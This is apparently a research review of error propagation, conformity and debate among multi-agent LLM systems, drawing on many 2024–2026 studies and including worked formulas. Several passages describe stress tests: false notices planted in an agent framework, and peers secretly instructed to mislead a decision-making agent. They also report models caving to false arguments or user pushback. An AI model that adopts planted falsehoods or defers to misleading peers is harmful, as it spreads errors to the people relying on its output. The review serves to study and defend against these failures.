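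More capable models may not be safer in a sequence. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) passed made-up credit applications through a chain of four agents: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. With a model of 3 billion parameters, the agents agreed about 90% of the time, and later agents corrected 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, the agents agreed over 99.9% of the time, and later agents corrected less than 0.1% of errors.

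The four agents might have agreed almost perfectly even without seeing one another's decisions, because they all read the same application and ran on the same model. The effect of the order is better evidence that later agents deferred. Bajaj and colleagues ran all 24 possible orders, and even with a 70-billion-parameter model the share of approved applications varied by at least 14 percentage points. It was lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did, so the first agent's judgement influenced the final decision.

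## How errors pass down a pipeline

The four agents in Bajaj and colleagues' credit chain almost never corrected one another. How much this lowers a pipeline's accuracy depends on the rate b of correcting flips (wrong to right) and the rate a of corrupting flips (right to wrong) at each stage.

### A chain with two rates

Let A_n be the share of items that are right after stage n. If the two rates stay constant,

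A_{n+1} = (1 − a)A_n + b(1 − A_n).

As with repeated revision at constant rates, accuracy settles at

A* = b/(a + b).

Each stage multiplies the distance between accuracy and A* by 1 − a − b. If a = 0.05 and b = 0.30, accuracy approaches 86%, and each stage closes 35% of the remaining distance. If b is only 0.05, with the same a, accuracy approaches 50%. In the table, the initial work is 80% right and a stays at 0.05.

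| Stages added | b = 0.30 | b = 0.05 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| 3 | 84% | 72% | 69% |
| 10 | 86% | 60% | 48% |
| Eventually | 86% | 50% | 0% |

If each of ten stages spoils one in twenty of the correct items it receives, and none repairs any errors, about 60% of the items that started out correct remain correct at the end.

Repairs do not always help either, because A* can be lower than the starting accuracy. If Llama-3.1-70B kept revising at the rates in Zhang's experiment, its accuracy would fall from 89% to 87%.

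### Passing work on, starting over and checking

Suppose a stage could do the task alone with accuracy q, and its mistakes are independent of those in the work it receives.

If the stage defers completely, a and b are both 0, and it passes on both errors and good work unchanged. Most real stages also add work of their own, such as a calculation, which can be wrong. A stage that never questions its input but makes a new mistake 5% of the time has a = 0.05 and b = 0, as in the last column above.

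If the stage ignores its input and starts over, its output is right with probability q whatever it received, so a = 1 − q and b = q. With q = 0.7 and 100 items of which 90 are right, it spoils 27 right items and repairs 7 wrong ones on average.

A stage can also mix the two, using its own answer with probability θ and otherwise passing on what it received. Then a = θ(1 − q) and b = θq. The θ cancels out of b/(a + b), so accuracy tends to q for any θ above 0. This indiscriminate stubbornness affects only how quickly the first stage's influence fades.

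To do better than q in the long run, a stage has to be choosy about what it redoes. Suppose it redoes wrong items with probability d and right items with probability f. Then b = dq and a = f(1 − q), and the odds of being right in the long run are

A*/(1 − A*) = [q/(1 − q)] × (d/f).

These are the stage's own odds of being right, multiplied by the ratio of its chance of redoing wrong work to its chance of redoing right work. The table uses q = 0.7 and input that is 90% right.

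| What each stage does | a | b | After one stage | After five stages | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything on | 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Redoes everything | 0.30 | 0.70 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Redoes a random half | 0.15 | 0.35 | 80% | 71% | 70% |
| Redoes 60% of wrong items and 10% of right ones | 0.03 | 0.42 | 92% | 93% | 93% |

In the last row, each stage is less accurate alone than the work it receives, and it still improves that work.

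### Following claims through three models

Measuring a and b in a real pipeline requires following claims from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B write in turn about ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written. The researchers split each text into single claims and gave the text a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for texts less supported by a set of reference facts.

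The average score over 250 chains of three agents fell from 0.42 to about 0.35 and then 0.27. Factual accuracy, scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that later agents remove unsupported claims but also lose some correct detail.

Part of this pattern comes from the choice of models. The averages for each model exactly match those for each position, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama last. Other runs varied the order. The final hallucination score was about 0.33 when GPT-5.3 went last and 0.42 when it went first, so a later position did help. But with Llama last, the score was about 0.27. The loss of accuracy looks like a difference between models, because GPT-5.3 scored about 0.79 in either position.

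Some of the improvement also doesn't require a second agent. When a single model revised its own text, its score improved from 0.42 to 0.37, about a third of the three-agent chain's gain.

The paper models each score as a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant, as in the two-rate chain. If the rates are constant, each step towards the final value should be smaller than the one before. The observed steps of about 0.07 and 0.08 did not shrink, which one might expect when a different model works at each stage.

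Of the cases tracked from one agent to the next, agents corrected an unsupported claim in 35%, left one unchanged in 21%, made one less wrong in 19%, made one more wrong in 7%, and deleted one in 11%. In another 4%, they damaged or needlessly removed a correct claim. These percentages are not b and a, because the breakdown leaves out correct claims that stayed correct. The 4% could therefore mean a high or a low rate of damaging or removing correct claims.

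### A false notice that nobody questions

Planting a known error makes it easier to see how far one mistake spreads. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in six widely used frameworks for running teams of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer or a quality-assurance role.

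Their model resembles one for the spread of a disease. Let s_i be the probability that agent i currently relies on the error. In the next round it is

(1 − δ)s_i + (1 − s_i)[1 − Π_j (1 − βs_j)],

where the product runs over the agents that agent i reads. An agent that relies on the error recovers at rate δ. Otherwise, each peer that relies on it has a chance β of passing it on.

In a chain, the fitted values were β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005, so agents nearly always accepted the notice and almost never dropped it. When every agent read every other, β was only 0.37, but repeated exposure made up for the lower value. An agent that reads five peers who all rely on the error has a 90% chance (1 − 0.63⁵) of adopting it in a single round.

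An outdated notice about a data source is hard to refute from inside a pipeline, so the agents may have had no evidence against it. The very low recovery rate therefore does not prove that agents are bad at checking.

In the two frameworks with a central agent, an error planted with that agent reached every agent. An error planted with a worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other, because it could spread only if the central agent adopted it.

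Xie and colleagues also derive a test that warns of early growth when β times the largest eigenvalue of the table of which agent reads which exceeds δ. The test works for groups whose messages circulate. In a pipeline where messages only move forward, the eigenvalue is 0, so the test never gives a warning, even though an error can still pass through every stage.

They use the term *consensus inertia* for the growing difficulty of correcting an error as other work comes to depend on it. If an early agent picks the wrong data source, later agents write code and tests that fit it, and a correction then conflicts with all of that work. In their test, agents had produced an average of 1.0 round of contaminated work before an intervention at step 2 and 3.9 rounds before one at step 6. This increase means that later corrections have more to undo, but it isn't evidence that agents resist them, because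 the count would rise even if late corrections worked as well as early ones. If agents do resist, b falls along the chain.

### A final decision-maker who hears several peers

Many pipelines end with one agent that reads several reports and decides. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. They gave it the answers and reasoning of five peers, some of which had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The questions covered academic subjects, social bias and the choice of software tools.

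Most models stayed accurate when one or two of their five peers were misleading, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. With all five misleading, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10%. Simply counting votes would produce much the same pattern. If the decision-maker's own view is right and counts as one vote, three wrong peers produce a tie and four put the wrong answer ahead by two. The mistake is to treat the peers as independent, but nothing in their messages shows that the wrong ones share an instruction to mislead.

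Misleading peers did more damage when they ran on a more capable model. Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate when its three misleading peers ran on the 14-billion-parameter version than when they ran on its own. The larger model resisted misleading peers better when they ran on the smaller one. A pipeline stage that defers to better arguments will usually benefit from working with a stronger model, but it will also be less likely to reject that model's mistakes.

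Argument length mattered even with a single misleading peer. On the social bias questions, extending that peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points when the question's text contained the answer, but hardly changed when the text left it open. Ko and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may react differently.

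An agent can pass on an error without intending to mislead. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one, two or all three agents in a debate a false passage, without telling any of them that it might be wrong. They chose passages that reliably misled a single agent. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than a vote among three agents that worked separately, one of which had read the same passage. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 percentage points better than a vote, though not for every model and task.

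The misinformed agent disagreed more often than the other agents, but it was no more persuasive than any other agent that disagreed. Peers that disagreed with it adopted its answer in 24 to 62% of cases when it spoke last in a round, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

Becker and colleagues also tried adding a checking stage, in which a verifier listed unsupported claims after the agents had stated their solutions and before they voted. This changed 2 to 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, so at least about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A one-sentence warning at the start that the extra information might be unreliable worked better. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised the accuracy of their vote by up to 18 points, and it did not measurably lower accuracy when the passage was true. In terms of the selective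 stage, the warning raised d without noticeably raising f.

### What "17 times more errors" means

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of practical tasks, from financial analysis to fixing software. It reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced while working, so they do not mean that teams gave 17 or 4 times as many wrong answers.

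| Arrangement | Reported amplification | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| All agents debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator and some peer messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Coordinator only | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The last column follows from the success rates. A single agent already failed 53% of the time, so no team could have failed even twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers a more general case, in which n workers err independently with probability p and nobody reviews their work. If one error spoils the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n times p. A team of four can therefore fail at most four times as often as one agent.

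In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, the amplification figure did not significantly predict success once they accounted for other features of the team. Their independent agents also differ from the voters in this report's baseline. A program joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so any agent's error could end up in the result.

Results varied by task far more than these averages suggest. On financial analysis, success rose from 35% with one agent to 63% with a team that had a coordinator. On a Minecraft planning task where each step depends on the last, success fell from 57% with one agent to between 17% and 35% with a team, depending on the kind of team. Errors passing between agents may have contributed, but teams also had to fit their messages into the same text limit as the single agent. Some teams used it to divide up a job that one agent finished in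 three steps.

### What summaries leave out

A stage can also harm a pipeline by dropping true information. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) looked for such losses in 600 records of research agents at work. When a search returned a single result, the agent's next message mentioned it 57% of the time. From this, the paper estimates that each extra layer of agents between the search and the final answer keeps 57% of the findings, so two extra layers keep 33%. A separate estimate, based mostly on one framework, is that about one in sixteen instructions between agents leads to work that misses the point.

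The 57% figure is probably too low for findings that matter, because an agent may skip a result that is useless. The figure also comes from searches by a single agent, not from summaries passed between agents.

Extra layers can help by filtering out errors. If 400 findings go directly to the agent that writes the answer, it is exposed to 400 possible errors. If 20 other agents first summarise 20 findings each, the writing agent reads only 20 summaries and never sees the errors they leave out. The two-rate chain captures neither this benefit nor the loss of true findings, because it treats every item as right or wrong and never as missing.

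### When later stages share a blind spot

The most serious weakness of the two-rate chain is that it assumes every wrong item is equally likely to be repaired. Early stages fix the easy mistakes, so the mistakes that remain are increasingly ones that no stage can detect.

Suppose 80 of 100 items are right at the start. Of the 20 wrong ones, 10 are ordinary mistakes that each stage repairs with probability 0.6, and 10 fall in a shared blind spot that no stage can repair. Each stage also introduces an ordinary mistake into 1% of the right items. A designer who measured the first stage would find a = 0.01 and b = 0.30, and would predict that accuracy levels off at 97%. It actually levels off at 89%. The repair rate b falls to 19% at the second stage and eventually to about 8%, even though each stage still repairs ordinary mistakes with probability 0.6.

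Copies of one model are especially likely to have such blind spots. A prior learned in training can make them worse by leading a later stage to replace a right answer with a wrong one the model tends to give. Using different models helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Each stage also needs access to the original question, as the treasure-chest example showed.

A check from outside the models avoids much of this problem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A computer program checks every step of a formal proof, so an invalid step fails no matter how many agents accept it. For such errors, d is 1 and f is close to 0, so d/f is very large. But the program does not check whether the agents have stated the right theorem, so a mistaken definition could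 still pass from agent to agent.

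## What debate does to group accuracy and shared errors

In a debate, unlike in a pipeline, every agent starts with its own complete answer, so the group could vote without debating. Debating is worthwhile only if it produces a better answer than that vote would, or makes it clearer when to trust the answer.

### Three agents that follow their majority

Suppose three agents, all copies of the same model, answer questions with two possible answers. Half the questions are easy, and each agent gets them right with probability 0.9. The other half are misleading, and each agent gets them right with probability 0.4. The agents err independently on any given question. They then read one another's answers, and each adopts the majority answer.

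| | Easy questions | Misleading questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average agent is right, before debate | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| An average agent is right, after debate | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| All three agree on the wrong answer, before | 0.1% | 21.6% | 10.9% |
| All three agree on the wrong answer, after | 2.8% | 64.8% | 33.8% |

Debate raises the average agent's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, but a vote on the agents' answers before debate would have been right 66.2% of the time. Per 100 questions, debate leads a lone wrong agent to the right answer about 27 times and a lone right agent to a wrong answer about 23 times. It also triples *wrong unanimity*, the share of questions on which all agents give the same wrong answer.

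Agreement also becomes a weaker sign that the answer is right. Before the debate, the agents are unanimous on about half of the questions and right on 78.5% of those. Afterwards, they are unanimous on every question and right on 66.2%.

Estornell and Liu's *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), an early theoretical account of this pattern, shows that debate can converge on the majority opinion when agents have similar abilities or give similar answers. If that opinion is a misconception the agents share, debate spreads it to the rest of the group. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) predicts that a group tips into a shared bias once conformity passes a threshold, which depends on the models' initial bias and the randomness of their answers.

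### Why expected belief can stay where it started

Choi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, debate does not change an agent's expected belief in the right answer. Their model works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each answer.

1. Each agent gives an answer at random, with probabilities equal to the shares of the colours in its urn.
2. It reads the answers of its peers and its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each.
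3. It answers again from the new mixture.

Suppose an urn holds S balls, a share p of which stand for the right answer. The agent reads n answers, each of which is right with probability p. It therefore adds np right balls on average, and its expected new belief is

(pS + np)/(S + n) = p.

A *martingale* is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. When three agents each start with 10 balls, 6 of them right, an agent's belief rises from 0.60 to 0.69 if all three first answers are right and falls to 0.46 if none are. Its average over all possible outcomes stays at 0.60.

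This result is about the average agent, not the group's vote. All the agents add the same balls and become more alike, so a later vote has fewer independent errors to cancel out. In this example, a vote is right 64.8% of the time before the exchange and 64.6% after one round.

The urn model also assumes that agents respond in proportion to the counts. The agents in the earlier example instead always adopt the answer of a two-to-one majority, so their average accuracy rose to that of the vote. Neither rule lets the group do better than its first vote, because neither uses information about which answer is right.

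Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting among five agents on seven tests, from arithmetic to common sense. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% accuracy with a vote, 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 72.4%, 69.3% and 67.6%. With three GPT-4 agents on four tests, accuracy with debate was within about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy with a vote.

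The average agent's accuracy changed little from round to round on most tests, as the theory predicts. On formal logic, though, Qwen's average fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds. The recorded rounds seem to begin after the first exchange, which could lower accuracy far more. On arithmetic, a Qwen agent was right 81% of the time alone, but the average was 54% in the first recorded round. A martingale cannot explain such a large drop, so the theory may describe later rounds better than the first exchange.

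Whether debate or voting appears more accurate can depend on how researchers extract answers from the agents' text. Choi and colleagues found that debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0% when they used an extraction method from earlier work. When they told agents to mark their final answers in a fixed format, voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%.

### What breaks the balance

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This holds when identical agents all read one another. In a line of three agents, it can fail after one round because the middle agent has read more answers than the others. But if all agents start with the same belief, these deviations cancel out over many debates, so each agent's expected belief still equals its starting belief. Changing the network alone therefore cannot make identical agents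 drift towards the truth in this model.

Differences between agents can change the group's expected average belief. An urn with more balls changes more slowly, so the number of balls acts as a kind of stubbornness. Suppose one agent has 20 balls and a belief of 0.8 in the right answer, and another has 5 balls and a belief of 0.5. After one exchange, their average belief rises from 0.65 to an expected 0.665. If the two beliefs are swapped, the average falls to an expected 0.635. As in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the group gains when the more accurate agents are also more stubborn.

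The balance also breaks if agents respond to the quality of arguments as well as to the number of answers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) represent this in *When Debate Helps* as extra balls for answers that seem well supported. Belief in the right answer rises only if that answer's share of the extra balls is larger than its share of the balls already in the urn. If two agents give a wrong answer, one gives the right one and the model had no initial preference, the right answer overtakes the wrong one only if it gets more than one extra ball beyond what the wrong one gets.

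Two other papers describe possible sources of this extra information. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief in the right answer rises if agents weight messages by confidence and that confidence tracks correctness. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the information comes from each agent's own critique of the arguments, and training makes these critiques favour the right answer more.

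Some theories with different assumptions are more optimistic. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a proof by Hu and colleagues (2025) that debate can beat a majority vote. That proof requires, among other conditions, that a correct answer is present at the start. The two results are compatible, and which one describes a real debate depends on whether its agents can recognise a correct answer when they read it.

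### Small gains and more shared errors

Batra and colleagues had three copies of a model debate for three rounds, and compared the results with a vote on the first answers and with a reflection control. They counted only questions where a program could read every agent's answer. Unreadable answers were most common before the debate, so including them would have made voting look worse than it was.

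| Model | Accuracy compared with the first vote | Wrong unanimity compared with reflection | Split groups that became unanimous on the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points (inconclusive) | +7.4 points | 73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points | 83% |

The last column covers groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement. Most settled on the answer that already had two votes, but 17 to 27% settled on another answer. The agents therefore did not always follow the majority, but the net benefit was small.

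Debate can increase a group's accuracy slightly while causing a larger increase in how often all its agents agree on a wrong answer. This is because a lone dissenter that joins a wrong majority makes the group unanimous without changing its vote.

Batra and colleagues also ran twelve rounds on 600 questions. By the end, 94 to 99% of the groups that had started divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% in the reflection control. Few agents were still changing their answers.

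### Counting effective independent voters

A group whose members make the same mistakes has fewer *effective independent voters* than members. We can estimate this number by scoring each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If each agent is right with probability p, its score has variance p(1 − p). If any two agents' scores have correlation ρ, their covariance is ρp(1 − p).

The variance of the share of agents that are right is the sum of the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

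p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

For m independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

m = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same derivation. Three agents count as three voters if ρ = 0, as 1.5 if ρ = 0.5 and as one if ρ = 1.

After twelve rounds of debate, the three agents in Batra and colleagues' experiment were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters on questions that had initially divided them, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection alone. These figures correspond to correlations between agents of about 0.90 to 0.97 with debate and 0.21 to 0.38 without it.

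Models can share errors without any contact. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports that the nine judges in Kohli's experiment had an average error correlation (ρ) of about 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. *Unanimously Bullish* reports a more extreme case, in which three separately produced trading signals had a correlation of 0.96 and were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

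Part of the correlation comes from differences between questions. In the example at the start of this section, the agents err independently on any given question, but across all questions their correctness has a correlation of 0.27 before the debate, because they all tend to be right on the easy questions and wrong on the misleading ones. By the formula, they count as 1.9 voters before the debate and one afterwards.

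The formula for the effective count matches the spread of the votes, but not the accuracy of the majority. Suppose that with probability 0.5 all agents copy one shared answer, and otherwise they answer independently. If each answer is right with probability 0.7, a very large group has an effective count of two. Its majority is still right 85% of the time, because it is right 70% of the time when the agents copy and almost always when they don't. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) uses this kind of copying to show that the effective count does not limit how much accuracy a group can gain by voting.

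*Odds Law* (2026) shows that, on questions with two answers, the accuracy of a large vote is limited by the share of questions on which the agents' shared influences make each of them more likely to be wrong than right. In the opening example, that share is half. A vote of five agents would be right 65.4% of the time, less often than a vote of three, and a very large group would be right only 50% of the time. If the agents were instead right 60% of the time on the harder half, their errors would still be correlated, but a large enough vote would almost always be right.

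### Agreement as a reason to trust an answer

A system that assists doctors could use disagreement among its agents to decide when to hand a case to a human. In their medical experiment, Nguyen Van and colleagues tested what happens to this signal after the agents read a report on one another's analyses. The table shows each percentage before and after this consultation.

| Model | Exam | Unanimous | Unanimous answers that were right | All questions: unanimous and wrong |
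|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | US | 81.2 → 96.8 | 89.9 → 84.5 | 8.2 → 15.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | US | 90.3 → 96.1 | 94.0 → 92.0 | 5.4 → 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | US | 55.8 → 83.7 | 79.9 → 70.9 | 11.2 → 24.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Vietnamese | 72.3 → 94.9 | 79.8 → 72.7 | 14.6 → 25.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Vietnamese | 79.4 → 90.8 | 76.0 → 71.7 | 19.1 → 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Vietnamese | 40.6 → 65.1 | 64.3 → 53.7 | 14.5 → 30.1 |

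In every row, agents agreed more often after consultation, but their agreement became less reliable. This is because unanimous final votes now included questions on which the agents had first disagreed, and these can't be distinguished by the final votes alone from questions on which they had agreed from the start. On the US exam, answers that were unanimous after consultation were right 81 to 94% of the time if the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58 to 63% of the time if they had first split two to one.

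The loss matters in practice, for example if a system hands the 20% of US questions with the least agreement to a doctor. With Qwen3-32B, 10.2% of the remaining answers were wrong when the first votes decided which questions to hand over, compared with 15.5% when the final votes did. Handing over no questions gave an error rate of 16.7%, so agreement after consultation was almost useless for choosing which ones to hand over. Keeping a record of the first votes is enough to preserve the signal.

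Using different models did not solve the problem. On the Vietnamese exam, a group of all three models was unanimous on 39.6% of questions before consultation and 78.9% after, but the accuracy of its unanimous answers fell from 86.3% to 73.5%. Most of the new agreement came from Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest member. Deferring to the others raised its accuracy from 47.5% to 63.1%. But the group was right 69.7% of the time, less than the 71.9% that Qwen3-32B reached alone by voting over five of its own answers.

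The agents saw only a summary and the opening of their own analysis, but the signal also weakened when they read one another's full analyses. The experiment used four-option exam questions and open models, so the effect could be larger or smaller for real cases or stronger models.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports an even faster loss of disagreement. One round of debate removed nearly all of it, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. A verification step relied on disagreement to find errors, so it corrected errors before the debate but had no effect afterwards.

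### When arguments correct a wrong majority

Debate did much better in an experiment with a wider range of models. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) analysed 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects with up to ten options per question. In each debate, three copies of one model answered and then revised their answers over three rounds. Debate overturned 251 correct majorities but corrected 804 wrong ones, so the final vote was about 8 percentage points more accurate than the first.

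Some of these corrections may not have required overturning a majority. With ten options, three agents can easily give three different answers, and Li and colleagues broke such ties by taking the alphabetically first answer. About 10% of the votes they checked were ties, most of them probably from before the debate. Any discussion that led the agents to agree on a plausible answer would improve on this tie-break.

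Extra thinking time does not seem to explain the whole gain from debate. A follow-up tested eleven set-ups of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Starting from the same first answers, agents that debated ended with more right answers than agents that revised privately. However, in every set-up, debate overturned some majorities that had been right.

Models differed greatly in how often they lost a correct majority. The one DeepSeek model tested never did, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 2.2% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B did 8.5% of the time, and six Qwen models averaged 25%. Sonnet and Llama revised their answers at almost the same rate (0.705 and 0.726), so the difference between them depends on when they changed their answers and to what, rather than on how often. Part of the gap could also come from larger initial majorities, if Sonnet's agents were more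 often unanimous when they were right.

Zhao and colleagues split the gain from debate into parts that show where it comes from:

gain = hR + uI − vL.

Here h is the share of questions on which at least one agent is right but the vote is wrong, and debate corrects a share R of these. No agent is right at first on a share u of questions, and debate finds the right answer to a share I of these. The vote is right on the remaining share v, and debate turns a share L of these wrong. Suppose h and u are 0.1 each and v is 0.8. If debate corrects 40% of the first group and 5% of the second but turns 3% of the third wrong, accuracy rises by 2.1 percentage points. If it turns 5.6% of the third group wrong, the gain disappears.

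In their own tests, ordinary debate among four agents averaged 74.8% accuracy with Qwen3-4B, compared with 71.6% for a vote over 20 independent answers. Much of this gain came from 60 moral questions, on which accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Without them, the gain was 0.8 points. With OLMo-3-7B, the average rose from 58.2% to 60.1%, but accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 88.3% to 85.3%.

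Another experiment separated the effect of discussion from that of the final judging step. Across four groups and five tests, judging the first answers directly raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%, while judging after three rounds of discussion gave 78.5%. The discussion itself therefore seems to have added about 2 percentage points.

It is less clear that good arguments were the cause. Zhao and colleagues showed agents correct or incorrect reasoning of equal length, with the stated answers removed. Agents favoured the right answer more after the correct reasoning, which the researchers interpret as sensitivity to the truth. But an agent that followed any argument to its conclusion would do the same. A stronger test would be whether correct reasoning persuades agents more often than equally plausible incorrect reasoning.

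In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found that debates in which agents engaged with one another's reasoning were more likely to end with the right answer. The link was especially informative when a wrong initial majority gave way to the right answer. However, their engagement scores are higher when agents change their answers, and a wrong majority cannot become right without such changes, so part of the link comes from how engagement was measured.

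Debate helped most clearly when the initial vote was weak or divided and at least one agent had found the right answer. Both conditions held when Pappu and colleagues gave very hard expert questions to mixed teams of strong 2025 models, and discussion was right twice as often as a vote.

Agents also need some way to recognise a right answer when one of them has it, such as an argument they can check or knowledge that their peers lack. In the medical study, at least one Llama-3.1-8B agent was right on 68.5% of the Vietnamese questions and the initial majority was right on 47.9%, but consultation raised accuracy to only 49.1%. Even in mathematics, where steps can be checked, agents may not recognise the right answer. Among the OLMo-3-7B agents, it was present on another 3 to 6% of the problems that the first vote got wrong, but the groups were less accurate after debating than that vote.

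## Ways to set how readily agents defer

A designer can change how readily agents defer by rewriting their prompts, training the models, attaching weights to their messages or changing which agents read which messages. Some of these methods make every agent more or less stubborn. Others are meant to make agents firmer when they are right, which raises the group's accuracy according to the covariance formula.

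### Telling agents how agreeable to be

The simplest method is to instruct the agents in their prompts. Du and colleagues (2023) found that prompts encouraging agents to rely on their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. Andries Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Should we be going MAD?*, instead told agents what percentage of the time to agree with each other. On medical exam questions, one debate format did best when agents were told to agree 90% of the time. That format normally tells one agent to argue against the other, so asking for agreement mainly removed opposition that didn't depend on which agent was right.

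In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested such instructions more systematically. They wrote eight prompts, ranging from one for a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and readily disagrees to one for a "peacemaker" that puts harmony above accuracy. Two agents then debated for five rounds under different combinations of these prompts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

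| Pair of agents | No instruction | Worst combination | Best combination | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen3-32B | 83.6 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 79.0 | 82.1 | 85.5 |

The best combinations gained 0.3 and 1.1 percentage points over no instruction. These gains are probably overestimates, because each is the best of 45 or 81 combinations tried on the same questions. Debate was still less accurate than one Qwen agent working alone. Prompts mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations for the mixed pair were 5.9 points apart. The worst combinations usually made both agents highly agreeable.

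Yao and colleagues recommend pairing an agreeable agent with a resistant one, but the evidence for this is weak. On CommonsenseQA, pairs did best when both agents were resistant. There is also no reason for the mixed pairing to help if the designer assigns the roles without knowing which agent is more likely to be right. Adding a third agent made a larger difference than most of the instructions. On MMLU-Pro, two uninstructed Qwen agents scored 66.6% and three scored 72.1%.

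Agents that more often gave up right answers during disagreements also scored higher on a rating of how much they echoed their peers, with a correlation of 0.90. This doesn't show that less echoing would raise accuracy, because the correlation covers only harmful switches, and an agent that copies a peer's right answer is echoing too. Yao and colleagues make a similar objection to *CONSENSAGENT*, in which Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang try to stop agents from reinforcing one another's responses. Such reinforcement can waste computing time by adding rounds before the group agrees, but an agent needs some agreeableness to accept a correction.

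### Training models to resist and to accept

A prompt can tell an agent to yield only to better answers, but the agent still has to recognise them. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to do this. Their method has four steps:

1. Two small models discuss a trivia question. At each turn, the speaker writes several alternative replies, some under instructions to resist persuasion and others under instructions to accept it. The discussion therefore branches like a tree.
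2. Each reply earns a point if its answer is right, plus all the points earned by the replies that follow from it. A reply that merely says "I disagree" can score well if it leads to the right answer later.
3. A program compares alternative replies to the same message and records which scored higher. It keeps equal numbers of examples in which the better reply resists and in which it accepts.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the higher-scoring reply of each pair.

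They also trained models only to resist or only to accept. The table shows how Llama-3.1-70B responded when an opponent argued for a false answer and when the user replied to every answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

| Training | Adopted the false answer | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
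| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

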